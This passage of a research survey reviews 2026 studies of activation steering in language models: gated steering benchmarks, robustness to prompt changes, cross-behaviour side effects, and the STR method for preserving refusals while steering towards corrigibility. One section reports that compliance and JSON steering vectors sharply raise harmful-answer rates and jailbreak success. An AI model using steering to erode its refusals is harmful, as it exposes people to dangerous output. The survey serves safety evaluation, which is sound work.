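| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
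| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 → 0.88 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.10 → 0.08 |
| A-PSR, all layers | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| S-PSR, one layer | 0.78 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.52 | 0.38 → 0.34 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

With English questions, restricting the gated method to one layer (S-PSR) made it worse on all three scores, probably because it needed a stronger intervention at that layer, which did more damage there. In the other languages, S-PSR lost slightly less relevance than A-PSR, but its gain in the concept was only half as large. LoRA lost less relevance than full fine-tuning for a similar gain in English, but the fine-tuning results cover only 13 concepts, compared with 50 for the other methods. For most methods, the concept still appeared in other languages, but the side effects grew. Of the 13 methods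 with a sizeable effect in English, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages.

SteerScope can't measure how well a gate separates intended from unintended prompts, because every answer in it is supposed to express the concept. A-PSR's gate only varies the intervention's strength from token to token. CAST might compare much more favorably with prompting when few inputs are intended.

### Ungated steering under harder conditions

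The other broad evaluations of 2026 tested only ungated steering. They are still relevant to confined methods because the model receives the same kind of vector once a gate opens.

In March, *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four steering methods, each at one fixed strength. To pass, a method had to change the intended behaviour, preserve general abilities and keep working under prompt changes such as an added role, a new template, translation or encoded text. The table shows how a CAA vector meant to reduce hallucination scored with an added role and with a new template. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores showing a stronger preference for the accurate answer.

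| | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 13B | Qwen 2.5, 7B | Gemma, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Steered | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Steered, with an added role | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Steered, with a new template | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

On the smaller Llama, adding a role removed more than half of the improvement, while on Qwen neither change did any harm. The unsteered scores are for the original prompts, so some of the loss may come from the new wording. Two other methods, both based on principal components, failed even on the original prompts, lowering the smaller Llama's score from 0.59 to 0.36. In a gated system, the detector could miss a changed prompt, or the change could weaken the vector's effect. Ding and colleagues tested only the vector.

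*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) compared ungated steering with prompting on more practical tasks. Prompting made three models follow simple format rules in 90 to 96% of answers, compared with 28 to 39% for the best steering method on each model. CAA shortened Llama 3.1's reasoning by 19% but lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 30.6%, while a prompt shortened it by 30% and lowered accuracy only to 47.2%. Steering did slightly better than prompting on conversations that required several tool calls, but the best result was only 10.5%.

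In August, Ong and colleagues published a cross-effect matrix that helps show which off-target behaviours a test should include. Each entry is the slope of one behaviour's score against the strength at which another behaviour is steered. They steered each behaviour at five strengths, generated about 128,000 answers per model to six kinds of prompt, and had a language model score each answer on all 67 behaviours. They then fitted a line to each behaviour's scores to get the slopes.

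The side effects had a lot in common. A single pattern, mostly a contrast between elaborate and terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. A test that covers only knowledge and mathematics could easily miss this pattern. But roughly half of the significant effects remain largely unchanged when the pattern is removed, so measuring only the length and detail of answers isn't enough either. The number of side effects also varied widely. On one model, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected 9.

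Similarity between vectors is a poor guide to what needs testing. One reason is that when two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases, which no symmetric measure can predict. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict how much it would change refusal. Ong and colleagues had more success by estimating how a steering vector would pass through later layers and what probes for other behaviours would then detect. Their method correctly predicted the direction of the major side effects in 68 to 78% of cases, without any steering.

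### What a harmless reference set can miss

A reference set of harmless prompts doesn't show how an intervention affects refusals of harmful ones. In February, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a developer might add for ordinary reasons in *Steering Externalities*. One made models more compliant, using 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, and the other made them answer in JSON. Both applied to every input, without a gate.

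The vectors worked as intended on harmless prompts. The compliance vector reduced refusals in all three models, from 18% to 1% in Gemma 7B, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 points. But on 400 harmful requests, the compliance vector raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector, though unrelated to safety, raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%. Both vectors also made existing jailbreaks more effective. The success rate of one automated method on Llama 2 rose from 77% without steering to 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

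Xiong and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the original and steered models at each token of an answer. It was largest in the first few tokens, especially on harmful prompts, and then quickly levelled off. They think this is because the opening words often determine whether a model refuses, and the rest of the answer continues in the same way. A small change at the start can therefore alter the whole answer.

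Averaging the divergence over a long answer can hide such a change. Suppose the divergence is 2 nats at each of the first three tokens and 0.01 at each of the next 97. The average is only about 0.07 nats, even though the opening has changed substantially. Siu and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the KL divergence for their filter at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses the first token of its answer. But they used Alpaca prompts, which the model would rarely refuse anyway, so the filter could reveal little about lost refusals. A useful check needs to measure divergence at the opening tokens and include some harmful prompts.

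As a possible remedy, Xiong and colleagues included harmful prompts in the data for the compliance vector. In a preliminary test, this reduced the harm and kept the benefit on harmless requests. A gate that opens only on harmless prompts might also help, but models tend to wrongly refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and gates make many errors on these.

### Training on the behaviours to preserve

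*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) proposed naming the behaviours to preserve and training the model to keep them while it is being steered. The method, supervised transcoder replacement, replaces the feed-forward block at the steering layer with a transcoder, a wide layer that imitates the block but uses only a few of its many features for any one token. Later steering may change only 256 of the transcoder's features.

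During training, a temporary steering vector pushes the model towards the intended behaviour. The loss has three parts:

L = L_target + KL(original‖steered) + KL(original‖unsteered)

L_target is low when the steered model shows the intended behaviour. The first KL term covers the protected behaviour, here the original model's responses to harmful requests. When steering is off, the second keeps the new layer close to the old one on target examples, harmful requests and ordinary text. After training, the researchers freeze the layer and discard the temporary vector. They can then compute new vectors with any method. KL-then-steer similarly trained models to tolerate steering, but only on ordinary questions.

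Yu and colleagues steered three models towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They measured it as the probability that a model chose the corrigible answer out of two. They trained the protection on harmful requests from one collection and tested it on 1,073 requests from three others. CAA and SSV ignore the protected behaviour when computing a vector, while OPIUM takes it into account. The table gives the results with the original layer and then with the STR layer.

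| Original layer → STR layer (%) | Gemma 3, 4B: corrigible | Gemma 3, 4B: harmful answers | Llama 3.1, 8B: corrigible | Llama 3.1, 8B: harmful answers | Gemma 3, 12B: corrigible | Gemma 3, 12B: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.1 → 78.5 | 11.4 → 10.9 | 76.7 → 79.3 | 17.2 → 16.3 | 73.2 → 78.2 | 10.9 → 11.1 |
| CAA | 80.3 → 79.5 | 45.9 → 14.5 | 83.2 → 82.2 | 25.8 → 14.4 | 81.5 → 84.1 | 32.8 → 12.3 |
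| SSV | 79.7 → 79.6 | 42.5 → 14.4 | 74.1 → 84.7 | 20.4 → 15.4 | 82.0 → 84.1 | 35.0 → 12.9 |
| OPIUM | 80.7 → 79.4 | 38.9 → 13.8 | 80.8 → 80.2 | 17.4 → 16.5 | 81.4 → 84.1 | 26.3 → 12.4 |

On the two Gemma models, STR removed 90 to 94% of the increase in harmful answers that steering had caused, with little or no loss of corrigibility. On Llama, harmful answers fell slightly below the unsteered rate, though the improvement for OPIUM could be due to chance. Putting the protection in the layer also worked better on Gemma than putting it only in the vector, which is what OPIUM does on the original model.

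But the intended effect was small, and some of it came from the added STR layer rather than from steering. On the smaller Gemma, the layer raised corrigibility by 1.4 points with steering off, and steering added only about one more. On the larger Gemma, the layer alone added 5 points. The layer's effect with steering off is an off-target change, since the model should then behave as it did before the layer was added.

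The new test collections are worded differently from the training data but test the same protected behaviour, so the results don't show whether STR protects behaviours that nobody specified, such as truthfulness or social behaviour. The main tests also include no harmless requests, so a model that simply refused more of everything would do well on them too. STR combines a KL penalty, a new layer and a limit on which features steering can change, but the main comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

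### Comparisons that are still missing

No study appears to compare gates, null-space projections, KL penalties and low-rank updates on the same task with the intended effect held equal. Some studies compare two of these techniques, such as DSAS against AlphaSteer for steering, and GRACE and WISE against AlphaEdit for editing facts. In each case, either the people running the test had developed one of the methods, or the gated methods may have been poorly tuned.

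Combinations have received even less attention. MELO puts a gate on a low-rank update, and Stickland and colleagues compared KL-then-steer with gated steering, but neither study tested a broad range of off-target behaviours. Siu and colleagues removed their KL filter whenever they used the gate, so their results don't show whether the two work better together.

Sheng and colleagues' jailbreak tests would be the easiest to extend. They already compare a projection, a gate and ordinary fine-tuning on the same models, with the same attacks and the same measures of lost ability. Repeating the fine-tuning with a KL penalty and at several ranks would test all four techniques on the same task. The comparison would still need a well-tuned gate, settings that give equal refusal rates, and tests of behaviours outside AlphaSteer's reference set.
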